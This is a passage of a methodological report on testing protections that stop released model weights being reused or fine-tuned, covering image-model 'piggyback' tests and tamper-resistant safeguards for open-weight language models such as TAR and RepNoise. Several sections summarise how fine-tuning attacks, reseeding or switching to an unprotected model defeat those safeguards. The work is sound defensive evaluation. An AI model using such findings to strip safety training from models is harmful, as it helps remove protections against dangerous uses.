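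Difficulty depends on the training settings as well as the dataset. Koh and colleagues' from-scratch network reached only 22.40% on SVHN with about 730 images, while Zhai and colleagues' reached 82.5% with 1,000. The networks and image sizes differed, but most of the gap is more likely due to Koh and colleagues training for 30 epochs, or about 340 updates, at one fixed setting. If so, much of their 39.57-point transfer gain on SVHN reflects faster training, and a fine-tuner starting from random weights could have achieved most of it by training for longer. A tester should therefore judge difficulty by training from scratch with the budget planned for the real test.

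Very simple images can also make a protection look more effective than it would be on harder ones. Hong and colleagues compared five methods of non-transferable learning on nine groups of datasets before any fine-tuning. On digits, Wang and colleagues' original method reduced average accuracy on the forbidden data from 56.0% to 12.2%, while permitted accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. On Office-Home, it reduced forbidden accuracy only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, it made the model nearly useless even on the permitted data, where accuracy fell from 45.6% to 7.6%. Hong and colleagues report fine-tuning attacks only on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, so their results don't show how well the protections would withstand fine-tuning on the harder datasets.

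### What the defender has already seen

A protection may work best on the images the defender used to build it. In Hong and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker fine-tuned on images from the same training portion of the forbidden data that the defender could use, and only the test images were separate.

The same problem affects the source-data test of Koh and colleagues. The disposal stage applied gradient collision to all of CIFAR-100, including the 5,000 images in CIFAR-100-10%, but used no images from STL-10 or SVHN. This may partly explain why piggyback accuracy fell so much further on CIFAR-100-10% than on the new tasks. Setting aside a tenth of the source images before disposal and fine-tuning on those would show how much of the difference this overlap explains.

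The tester can also keep the data separate by using a second dataset for the same kind of task. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) uses two collections of vehicle photographs, Stanford Cars and VMMRdb-196, each with 196 categories of vehicle model. If a defender had built a protection with one, the tester could attack with the other.

Testing on new images from a known task doesn't measure how the protection performs on a task the owner never considered. Hong and colleagues distinguish methods that use samples of the forbidden domain from methods that use only permitted data, which they blur or restyle to stand in for everything else. An owner worried about free riders has only the permitted data, so at least one piggyback task should stay hidden from the owner until the protection is final.

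Zhai and colleagues treat all 19 tasks as a test set and forbid pre-training on any of them, even on the images without their labels. Researchers may search for good settings on each task, but they can't tailor the range of the search to that task. By the same logic, a dataset no longer counts as unseen once an owner has adjusted a protection after seeing the piggyback accuracy on it.

### How many images to give the fine-tuner

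Sampling ratios are hard to compare across datasets because the full datasets differ in size. Ten per cent of CIFAR-100 is ten times as many images as ten per cent of STL-10.

| Dataset | Full training set | Images given to the fine-tuner | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-1% | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100-10% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| STL-10-10% | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| SVHN-1% | 73,257 | about 730 | about 73 |
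| TinyImageNet-6% | 100,000 | 6,000 | 30 |

Koh and colleagues tested whether the size of the piggyback dataset changes the result, using the models with CIFAR-100 as the source task and CIFAR-10-1% as the permitted task. They varied the sampling ratio from 1% to 100% for CIFAR-100 (500 to 50,000 images) and from 0.01% to 100% for SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the models ranked in the same order at every ratio. The network trained only on the permitted task had the lowest piggyback accuracy, followed by gradient collision, random labels, uniform output, negative cross-entropy and the unprotected model. On both datasets, the models' accuracies converged as the ratio neared 100%.

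The measured benefit of a protection depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Koh and colleagues conclude that size has little effect on the validation of knowledge disposal, which is fair for the ranking on source data. But an owner who tested only with the full dataset would see almost no difference between the protected and unprotected models. That similarity is real, because a fine-tuner with 73,257 labelled photographs of digits has little need for someone else's weights. In VTAB, which used a larger network, the average gain from pre-training likewise fell from 12.0 points with 1,000 labels to 4.7 with the full datasets.

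Very small samples are uninformative for a different reason. A ratio of 0.01% gives about seven SVHN images, fewer than the ten digits the model has to learn.

Yan (2026) gives a worked example with *SpanKey*, a scheme that locks a model with a secret numerical key. The user's software adds the key's signal to the network's internal values, and without a valid key the network assigns almost every input to an extra "reject" class. Yan attacked a locked network by replacing its output layer with one without a reject class, then training for ten epochs on a few labelled images.

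| Labelled images | All weights fine-tuned (%) | From scratch (%) | Transfer gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9 | 64.8 | 33.1 |
| 100 | 98.7 | 72.3 | 26.4 |
| 500 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.9 | 93.4 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 | 99.1 | 96.9 | 2.2 |

The dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which the locked network had already been trained on for the same task. The experiment therefore tested recovery on source data. Recovery was also especially easy because Yan copied the weights for the ten digits from the old output layer into the new one. The attacker only had to restore an ability the network already had, so the results do not show how useful its features would be for another task.

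The fine-tuned accuracy hardly changes from one row to the next, and the gain shrinks because the from-scratch network improves with more images. A tester who tried only the 5,000-image sample would find a gain of 2.2 points and might conclude that the weights were of little value. Yet the locked network reached a higher accuracy with 50 labels than the from-scratch network did with 5,000, so the weights saved the attacker at least 99% of the labelling. A test at a single sample size cannot show both facts, which is a reason to measure the area between the two learning curves.

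The table has no unlocked network for comparison, so readers can't calculate a retained share or tell whether the lock slowed the attacker. Yan also fixed the number of epochs, so the run with 50 images processed a hundredth as many examples as the run with 5,000. Some of the 33.1-point gain may therefore come from stopping the from-scratch network too early. A tester can avoid this by giving small samples more epochs, or by training every model until its validation accuracy stops improving.

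### Using an existing collection of tasks

There is no standard set of datasets for piggyback tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is little infrastructure for evaluating how easily people can tamper with open-weight models in general. For image models, though, a tester can borrow the datasets researchers use to study ordinary transfer learning.

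VTAB is the most useful starting point. It has seven tasks on ordinary photographs, four on medical or aerial images, and eight that involve judging something about a scene, such as the number of objects or their distance. All 19 are classification tasks, so one fine-tuning script can run them all. In the standard version the fine-tuner gets 1,000 labelled images per task, which Zhai and colleagues suggest dividing into 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings. They estimate that fine-tuning and evaluating one ResNet-50 on the whole collection takes three hours on one Nvidia P100, an older graphics processor. That is short enough to make testing a protected and an unprotected model side by side practical.

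Compared with the datasets Koh and colleagues used, VTAB would add tasks far from the source and a fixed sample size. But its headline score, the average over all 19 tasks, is a poor summary of how well a protection works. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) evaluated 32 models on VTAB and found that the top-ranked model could change depending on which groups of tasks were scored. In a piggyback test, the average would also include tasks on which the unprotected model gives no gain for a protection to remove. Results for each task, or at least each group, are more informative.

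Other collections are better for particular purposes. *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) uses two of them, FGVC and HTA, alongside VTAB. FGVC contains five datasets of birds, flowers, dogs and cars, which would test whether a protected model still captures the fine visual detail needed to separate similar classes. HTA contains ten datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so a tester could repeat some of Koh and colleagues' measurements and extend them to textures, food and traffic signs.

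For very small samples, *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers FewTrans, which has ten datasets and a procedure for handling training settings when there are too few labels for a realistic validation set. *Unleashing Foundation Vision Models* (2025) combines ten benchmarks, several from fields where labelled images are scarce, such as tissue slides, diseased apple leaves and faults in industrial equipment. Free riders might find pre-trained weights especially attractive in such fields.

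More datasets do not always bring more information. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined the benchmarks for methods that predict which pre-trained model will transfer best. The same models did well on every dataset, so a simple rule that ignored the dataset could beat sophisticated methods. Similarly, a tester may learn little more about a protection from five datasets of ordinary photographs than from one or two. The tester would do better to add a task on which the protections might plausibly rank differently.

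### A selection procedure

1. List every dataset the owner used for pre-training, for the permitted task, and for building or adjusting the protection. Remove any of those images from the new tasks.
2. Ask the owner to set aside part of the source data before applying the protection, and use it for the recovery test. If that is no longer possible, collect new images of the same classes.
3. Choose at least three new tasks that share no classes with the permitted task. One should be close to the source and one far from it, and one should resemble the use the owner most wants to prevent. Keep at least one hidden from the owner until the protection is final.
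4. Before testing the protected model, fine-tune the unprotected model on each task and train the same architecture from scratch. If the from-scratch network is close to random guessing, train it for longer before judging the task. Unless a task represents a feared misuse, replace it if the transfer gain is below about ten points, because variation in the from-scratch baseline could hide a change in so small a gain.
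5. Use at least three sample sizes, such as 10, 50 and 250 images per class, and include the number of labels a real fine-tuner could afford. Draw several random samples of each size, with equal numbers from every class, and give the same samples to every model.
6. Report the results for each dataset and size separately, with the number of images as well as the sampling ratio.

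## Baselines and fair comparison

Whether a piggyback accuracy of 58% is good or bad for the owner depends on the accuracy the fine-tuner could have reached without the protected weights. The tester can measure this by fine-tuning other starting networks on the same piggyback images with the same budget, and six such networks are worth considering.

| Starting network | Question it answers |
|---|---|
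| Random weights | Do the released weights help at all? |
| Trained only on the permitted task | How much help would remain if the owner removed all the source knowledge? |
| Original pre-trained network | How much help was there before adaptation? |
| Unprotected released model | How much help did the protection remove? |
| Same model with a rival protection | Would a simpler treatment have done as well? |
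| Best other public model | How much does this release add to what the fine-tuner can already get? |

### Random weights

A tester needs a from-scratch baseline to tell whether the weights contained anything worth protecting. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, for example, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on images scrambled with a secret key. The key determines how to shuffle the pixel values within small blocks of the image, which values to invert and which to encrypt. A user with the right key scrambles new images the same way and gets nearly normal accuracy. With a wrong key and blocks of four by four pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell below 5%.

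MaungMaung and Kiya then simulated a thief who ignores the key and fine-tunes the CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10. They trained either the last layer or the whole network for 25 epochs.

| Starting network | Linear probing (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 72.85 | 90.60 |
| Shuffled | 44.14 | 83.46 |
| Inverted | 36.70 | 83.52 |
| Encrypted | 52.29 | 86.18 |
| All three combined | 26.47 | 71.10 |

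They concluded that the protected networks still transfer, though less well than the unprotected one. They also noted that 90.60% is fairly close to their baseline of 95.45%, which comes from an unprotected ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They mention pre-trained weights only for their ImageNet network, so the CIFAR-10 network almost certainly started from random weights. If so, the thief would have scored about five points higher by training from scratch than by using the stolen network, and the stolen weights gave no gain for the protection to remove.

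The two figures come from different training settings, however. The baseline trained for 200 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.2, while fine-tuning ran for 25 epochs and started at 0.001. A from-scratch run of 25 epochs might have scored below 90.60%, in which case the stolen weights would have saved the thief some training time. But training a ResNet-18 on small images takes little compute, so few thieves would have to stop at 25 epochs. The experiment shows that protected weights are a worse starting point than unprotected ones for a short run at a low learning rate. To find out whether either set of weights was worth stealing, the tester would need to train from scratch for 25 epochs and fine-tune the unprotected network for 200.

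In another test, MaungMaung and Kiya had the thief retrain the protected CIFAR-10 networks with a forged key on 500 images, which gave accuracies between 32.30% and 46.28%. They compared this with the accuracy under the correct key, which was above 90%, and concluded that the thief could not use the model to its full capacity. A baseline trained from random weights, which they did not include, might have shown a much stronger result for the defence. Koh and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 35.12% when trained from random weights on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The training settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the stolen networks helped the thief little more than random weights would have.

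### The owner's other networks

Even if a protection removes all the source knowledge, the released weights still contain what the permitted task teaches, and this may help an unauthorised fine-tuner. Testers can estimate how much it helps by fine-tuning a network trained only on the permitted task. Without this baseline, they might blame the protection for help that no protection could remove without harming performance on the permitted task.

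Koh and colleagues included this baseline, a network trained only on the permitted task. The gradient collision model was 15.9 points more accurate than the baseline on CIFAR-100-10% and 24.5 points more accurate on SVHN-1%, although they described the two as behaving relatively similarly across dataset sizes. Some of these gaps may come from the baseline's low accuracy on CIFAR-10. A tester could correct for this by training the baseline on more permitted-task images until its accuracy on that task matches the released model's.

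Testing the original pre-trained network shows how much help was available before the owner adapted it. Adaptation alone can overwrite some source knowledge, so a tester who compared the protected model directly with the original would wrongly attribute that loss to the protection. The loss was negligible in Koh and colleagues' experiments, but they adapted the network on very few images. An owner who adapts for longer, on more data, could cause a larger loss. Outside testers can rarely run this comparison because the owner keeps the original network private.

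The most important comparison for judging a protection is the unprotected released model, which should differ from the protected model only in lacking the protection. Many protections involve extra training, so the control should get the same number of extra steps on the same data, without the part of the loss meant to hinder reuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology documents from a language model's training data and repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts.

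### Rival protections

A protection method can improve on the unprotected model and still be a poor choice if a simpler method would have done as well. For a fair comparison, the simpler methods need the same data and as much tuning as the new one.

Glarou and Jaggi took more care than most to make their comparisons fair. Their method, DETER, interrupts a language model's pre-training at regular intervals to make it worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One baseline was RMU, which takes a finished model and steers its internal response to unwanted text towards a random vector. They gave RMU as much medical text as DETER used. Another baseline hides individual medical words during pre-training, and they chose how many to hide so that it would harm general performance as much as DETER did. They also searched separately for the fine-tuning learning rate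 and schedule that worked best against each model.

Testing rival protections at their published default settings can make them look worse than they are. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test suite for protections on language models and searched for better settings for two of them. On one model, the default version of a protection called Booster lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the tuned version lowered it by 0.08. Tuning reduced the damage in five of six cases, although no version withstood a full-strength attack.

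A tester may still have good reason to leave out a well-known competing method. O'Brien and colleagues used a related method instead of TAR, which trains a language model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, because TAR is expensive and delicate to run and earlier evaluations had found that it damaged fluency and unrelated abilities. If testers state their reason for omitting a method, readers can judge whether leaving it out makes the new method look better than it is.

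### The best other public model

Instead of using the released model or random weights, a fine-tuner can start from a different model that they download. Including this baseline measures the risk the release adds. If a public network gives the same accuracy on the piggyback task, the fine-tuner has little reason to use the released model, and withholding or protecting it would prevent little harm.

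Few attackers can afford to pre-train a language model, so the from-scratch baseline often doesn't reflect what an attacker would do. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker won't try to do so. But an attacker can get around the safeguards at almost no cost by downloading a comparable unprotected model.

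Hossain and colleagues scored how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests after fine-tuning and other attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and TAR reduced this by 0.12. But the worst attack on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an unprotected model of similar size, reached 0.90, so an attacker held back by TAR could switch to Mistral. This score mostly reflects a model's willingness to answer, whereas a piggyback test measures how well a model learns a task. Even so, a free rider can switch models just as easily as this attacker.

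The main objection to using a public model as the baseline is that the comparison does not measure leakage. The released weights could contain everything the network learned from the owner's private data, and the comparison would still show no added benefit if the public model were equally good. The public model will usually differ in architecture, size and training data, so the tester can't attribute the difference in accuracy to the source knowledge or to the protection. The public model may also have been trained on the piggyback test images.

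The baseline also changes over time. A new public release can reduce the added risk to zero even if the owner's weights haven't changed. If every owner justified an unprotected release by citing the others, none would have a reason to protect their weights. The comparison is most informative for a model that is clearly ahead of its public competitors.

The best public alternative is therefore the better baseline for deciding whether to release a model, and the unprotected model is the better baseline for judging the protection. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows why the two should stay separate. They did not train their models to compete with the best open models of similar size, so a real attacker would probably choose another one. That does not weaken their evidence about filtering, because it comes from comparing models that differ only in their training data. A tester who reports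 the public alternative should name the model and give the date.

### Comparing protections at equal usefulness

The easiest way to lower piggyback accuracy is to ruin the model. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise would give strong resistance to tampering. It would also reduce the transfer gain to about zero, which would look like a perfect score to a tester who didn't check the model's performance on the permitted task.

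Real protections can come close to this. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR had reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 0.08 of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Ruining a model doesn't necessarily make it safe, either. Two other methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the scores of Llama models from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet attackers could still make those models answer most harmful requests.

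The secret-key networks were also less accurate on CIFAR-100, scoring between 68.20% and 73.11% with the correct key, compared with 77.67% for the unprotected network. Some of their lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect worse features in general. Worse features can't explain the whole drop, though, because the network with all three kinds of scrambling and the one with only shuffling and encryption scored almost the same on CIFAR-100 (68.20% and 68.48%) but reached 71.10% and 79.67% on CIFAR-10.

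Koh and colleagues adjusted λ, the weight on the unlearning loss, until their protected models had similar accuracy on the permitted task. With CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10-1% as the permitted task, a gap remained: gradient collision scored 68.96% on the permitted task and uniform output scored 71.41%. Gradient collision's lower piggyback accuracy could therefore be the result of greater overall damage to the model.

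Two results in the same paper answer this objection. Random labels scored 69.00% on the permitted task, almost the same as gradient collision, but its piggyback accuracy on CIFAR-100-10% was still 10.4 points higher. With STL-10-10% as the permitted task, negative cross-entropy did worse than gradient collision on both measures, with 60.86% against 61.53% on the permitted task and a piggyback accuracy on CIFAR-100-10% of 57.75% against 45.16%.

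A trade-off curve allows a more general comparison. Koh and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 1 for each loss and plotted permitted-task accuracy against piggyback accuracy. Increasing λ lowers both, so each loss produces a curve, and readers can compare methods at any level of permitted-task accuracy instead of relying on one setting per method. The best methods combine high permitted-task accuracy with low piggyback accuracy. At the same piggyback accuracy, gradient collision kept much more permitted-task accuracy than its rivals, whose permitted-task accuracy collapsed even while piggyback accuracy was still high. The 2.45-point mismatch in the main results therefore can't explain gradient collision's advantage.

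These curves cover only one pair of source and permitted tasks, with CIFAR-100-10% as the piggyback dataset. An owner worried about new tasks would want the same curves for STL-10 and SVHN, where gradient collision removed much less of the gain.

A curve can also show when a protection is stronger than it needs to be. Tamirisa and colleagues tested two weightings of the tamper-resistance term in TAR's loss. The table gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions before any attack, and accuracy on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge after fine-tuning, averaged over 26 attacks. LLMU is an earlier unlearning method. Random guessing would score 25%.

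| Protection | General knowledge before attack (%) | Bioweapons questions after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 61.3 |
| TAR, weight 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| TAR, weight 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered general knowledge by 7.8 points and accuracy after attack by only another 4.7 points. The lower weight also allows a fairer comparison with LLMU, because the two models are then only three points apart in general knowledge. TAR still leads by more than 21 points. Tamirisa and colleagues used the higher weight for their main result. However, the figures after attack have not held up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy above 60% with three of the original attacks just by repeating each with different random seeds.

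Models that match on one measure of usefulness may differ on others. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest models, DETER and the method that hides medical words each increased the prediction loss on general text by 0.02. On questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine, DETER increased the loss by 1.01 and the other method by 0.80. At 521 million parameters the two were similar on both measures, and the fine-tuner needed about nine times as much medical text to undo DETER. The larger models are therefore better evidence for DETER. A piggyback tester should likewise check some tasks close to the forbidden one, since an average over unrelated tasks could hide the damage.

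A tester can set a limit on how much usefulness the model loses to the protection or to the attack, and the two limits serve different purposes. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if it lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. Without this limit, full fine-tuning could make Qwen3-8B more compliant while its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that might be little use to anyone planning harm. But the limit is relative to the score before the attack, so it doesn't penalise a protection that has already ruined the model. To detect that damage, the tester has to compare the protected model with the unprotected one. A piggyback test for free riding should not require the fine-tuned model to keep its other abilities, because a free rider needs only the piggyback task to work.

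A tester can run each protection at about five strengths and discard any setting that lowers accuracy on the permitted task by more than the owner will accept. The fairest comparison is then between each protection's lowest remaining piggyback accuracy. Every protection should have the same number of settings and random seeds, because the lowest of many noisy results tends to look better than the lowest of a few.

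### Does permitted fine-tuning still work?

An owner may want customers to adapt the model for approved purposes, in which case accuracy at release is only part of its usefulness. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, included this in a set of four conditions for a protected language model:

- *Resistance* means that harmful fine-tuning never takes the model above a harm threshold φ. A weaker version requires only that crossing the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can afford.
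- *Stability* means that the protected model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the unprotected one, before any fine-tuning.
- *Generalisation* means that resistance holds when the attacker's data differ from the data used to build the protection. The new data may come from the same domain or, in a harder test, from another one.
- *Trainability* means that the protected and unprotected models reach about the same performance on a harmless new task, in about the same number of steps.

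In a piggyback test, resistance corresponds to low piggyback accuracy, and stability corresponds to preserved accuracy on the permitted task. If the worry is free riding, the from-scratch baseline is a natural choice for φ.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. They include it because people with harmless projects would otherwise have a reason to try to break the protection. Trainability also conflicts with the aim of stopping every free rider, because a protection can't block all unlicensed tasks and leave the model easy to train on arbitrary harmless ones. An owner with that aim can ask for trainability only on the permitted task.

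A small demonstration in the same paper shows how a protection can pass one of these checks and fail another. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse harmful questions while raising its loss on harmful answers. After 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning, its harmfulness was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. Applying the protection had barely changed its loss on ordinary text, so it also appeared stable. But it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data. They chose this task because the original model did badly on it without training, which left room for improvement.

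The harmfulness score was low because, by the fiftieth step of harmful fine-tuning, the model was producing useless strings of disconnected words. The protection also failed at a slightly higher learning rate. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of the conditions and say that the method is not good enough to serve as a baseline.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2024. They fine-tuned two models protected with TAR on economics texts for two epochs, then tested them on multiple-choice economics questions. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the model protected against bioweapons knowledge, and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the one protected against chemical weapons knowledge. Accuracy on the weapons questions stayed close to guessing, at 30.1% and 27.5% respectively. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that strong tamper resistance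 can be compatible with harmless fine-tuning.

The comparison leaves out an unprotected model given the same economics training. The protected models had lost about 12 points of general knowledge, so some of the improvement may have come from recovering economics knowledge that the protection had damaged. If an unprotected model had started at 68% and improved to 73%, customers would still have been much better off without TAR. The learning rate was also low, at a tenth of the rate in many of the attacks. The paper warns that harmless users could end up with a poor model if their data included any of the forbidden material.

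Later evaluations have weakened the case further. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's usefulness dropped noticeably across a wider range of tasks than the original paper tested, and that the updated version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. When they fine-tuned it on the biology texts that TAR was supposed to leave intact, it regained most of its accuracy on the bioweapons questions, although the texts should not have taught it the forbidden material. Another protection, RepNoise, lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. The economics result may therefore reflect the choice of subject and the gentle settings more than the effects of permitted fine-tuning in general.

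A fuller test would fine-tune the protected and unprotected models on the same new data for the permitted task, with a learning rate chosen separately for each model. It would then compare their final accuracy and the number of steps they needed. In Koh and colleagues' setting, the new data could be CIFAR-10 images that neither model had seen. The tester should then repeat the piggyback test on the fine-tuned models, because an honest customer's training may accidentally remove the protection, and anyone who obtains the customer's version would benefit from its removal.

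## How hard the tester must try

Each piggyback accuracy belongs to one training recipe, the A in the definition that Koh and colleagues give, and a fine-tuner who gets a poor result can simply try another one. The owner needs to know the highest accuracy that any recipe can reach within the fine-tuning budget:

Acc_best(θ_0) = max over A of Acc_pl(θ_0; A).

Each run tries one recipe, so its piggyback accuracy is a lower bound on the best accuracy a fine-tuner could get from the weights, apart from chance variation in the test set. A high accuracy therefore proves that a fine-tuner can get good performance from them, but a low one shows only that one recipe failed.

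The from-scratch baseline is also a lower bound, so the transfer gain is the difference between two lower bounds and can be too high or too low. A tester who searches carefully for good settings for the from-scratch network, but fine-tunes the protected model with default settings, will make the protection look better than it is.

### SOPHON

SOPHON, the protection from Deng and colleagues, shows how much the recipe can matter. It tries to leave the weights in a region that fine-tuning on the forbidden task cannot easily escape, and it does so by alternating two kinds of update. For the first, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on forbidden data for 50 steps, measures the copy's error on other forbidden images after every step, and adjusts the original weights to make that error larger. The second is ordinary training on permitted data. Together they approximately minimise

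−(error on the forbidden task after fine-tuning) + μ · (error on the permitted task),

where μ sets the balance. The simulated attacks all used Adam, a common optimiser, with learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and batch sizes between 50 and 250. The defender repeated the cycle 800 times.

Ordinary cross-entropy works badly for the first kind of update because its gradient grows as the model gets worse, so training tends to diverge. Deng and colleagues replaced it with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero as p does.

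The main experiment had the same set-up as the test of non-transferable learning, with ImageNette as the permitted task and CIFAR-10 as the forbidden one. The network was a CAFormer with 53.9 million weights. Protection lowered its accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. Fine-tuning then ran for 20 epochs using SGD with momentum, and results were averaged over five seeds. The from-scratch baseline was again 62.7%, and the fine-tuned networks reached the following accuracies.

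| Starting network | New last layer only (%) | All layers, new last layer (%) | All layers, old last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 44.5 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Protected | 10.4 | 13.3 | 15.2 |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the protected weights seemed a much worse starting point than random ones. The result held for four other architectures and four other forbidden datasets, where accuracy after 20 epochs stayed below 20%. But all of those tests used SGD with momentum. Deng and colleagues compared optimisers only on the main network, where the choice mattered a great deal.

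| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs (%) | Unprotected, 20 epochs (%) | Protected, 10 epochs (%) | Protected, 20 epochs (%) | Protected, 50 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 | not reported |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.1 | 10.4 | not reported |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 17.6 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 10.0 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

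With Adam, the protected model's transfer gain was −13.3 points after 20 epochs and +12.1 points after 50. With Adadelta, it rose from −8.0 to +14.4. The 50-epoch gains are relative to baselines trained for 20 epochs, but those baselines had almost stopped improving by then. On this comparison, the retained share is 46% for Adam and 63% for Adadelta.

Deng and colleagues reported the longer runs and described the final accuracies as slightly better than training from scratch. They argued that the attacker needs about ten times the effort to get this improvement, 40 to 50 epochs instead of 3 or 4, and concluded that SOPHON is still robust to all five optimisers. Yet by their own definition, an attacker who beats the from-scratch baseline, but not the unprotected model, has partly succeeded. The conference's reviewers made the same point, and added that the paper covers only some of the ways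 to train a model.

The two efforts being compared also produced unequal results. The from-scratch network approached its limit within a few epochs, but that limit was about 64%, and no from-scratch run in the table came near 75%. The attacker's extra epochs produced a better model. Fifty epochs here is about 12,500 training steps, which is not much for a network of this size. The experiment supports the claim that SOPHON delays fine-tuning considerably, but not that it makes fine-tuning impossible.

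Even the delay may be somewhat overstated. Deng and colleagues say they split the forbidden training images evenly between the defender and the fine-tuner. But their 250 steps per epoch at a batch size of 200 come to 50,000 images, which is the whole CIFAR-10 training set. If the two sets overlapped, the fine-tuner was partly training on images the defender had already used to build the protection.

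### Optimisers and small gradients

The three optimisers that eventually worked all adjust each weight's step size according to the size of its past gradients, so a weight with very small gradients can still move a useful distance. Under plain SGD, it would hardly change. A protection that works partly by shrinking gradients is therefore likely to look stronger under SGD than under Adam.

This matters for the original piggyback results because every run in *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning* used SGD with momentum. Gradient collision works partly by shrinking gradients, so its piggyback accuracies may be further below the true maximum than those of the other losses. Gradient collision's lead of more than ten points on CIFAR-100-10% might remain after a search over optimisers, but we can't tell from the published runs.

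The tester still needs to do the search when a protection has theoretical support. Some protections aim to raise the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the forbidden task's loss. The usual justification is a bound for gradient descent with a fixed step size. After t steps, the squared distance to the best weights is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value, so a large κ makes the bound fall slowly. But *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that this is only an upper bound, and the real distance may fall much faster. The bound also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, or shaped like a single bowl, and a deep network's loss is not.

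### Learning rates and layers

Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, varied the learning rate and which layers the fine-tuner updated. Their protection sets selected weights to zero so that the network can still do its permitted task but loses features useful for the forbidden one. They compared it with the non-transferable learning of Wang and colleagues and with CUTI, a later method that separates the features two domains share from those specific to one. The permitted data were MNIST and the forbidden data were USPS, both collections of handwritten digits. The fine-tuner had 10% of the USPS data and a VGG-11, an older image network. The table gives accuracy on USPS as a fraction.

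| Layers updated | Learning rate | Non-transferable learning | CUTI | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10⁻³ | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| All | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| All | 10⁻⁵ | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Last only | 10⁻³ | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Last only | 10⁻⁴ | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Last only | 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning all the layers at a learning rate of 10⁻³ puts CUTI well ahead of non-transferable learning. At 10⁻⁵ the order reverses, and the CUTI model reaches 96%. Linear probing is just as sensitive to the learning rate, with CUTI ranging from 7% to 73%. No single learning rate is worst for all three protections, so a tester who picks one in advance will unintentionally favour some protection. Ding and colleagues used 10⁻³ for their main results, including their curve-based metric, and this choice probably made CUTI look stronger than it is.

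Pruning did best at every learning rate with all layers updated, and its highest accuracy was 32%. This is better evidence than a single run, but it covers only three learning rates on one pair of datasets. The table has no from-scratch or unprotected row, so it can't show how much transfer gain there was to remove.

Linear probing alone is a poor test of a protection. In the SOPHON experiment, the unprotected model reached only 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with linear probing, 18 points below training from scratch, but 85% with full fine-tuning. A tester who used only linear probing would have wrongly concluded that the original weights were useless for this task.

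### What the 2025 benchmark found

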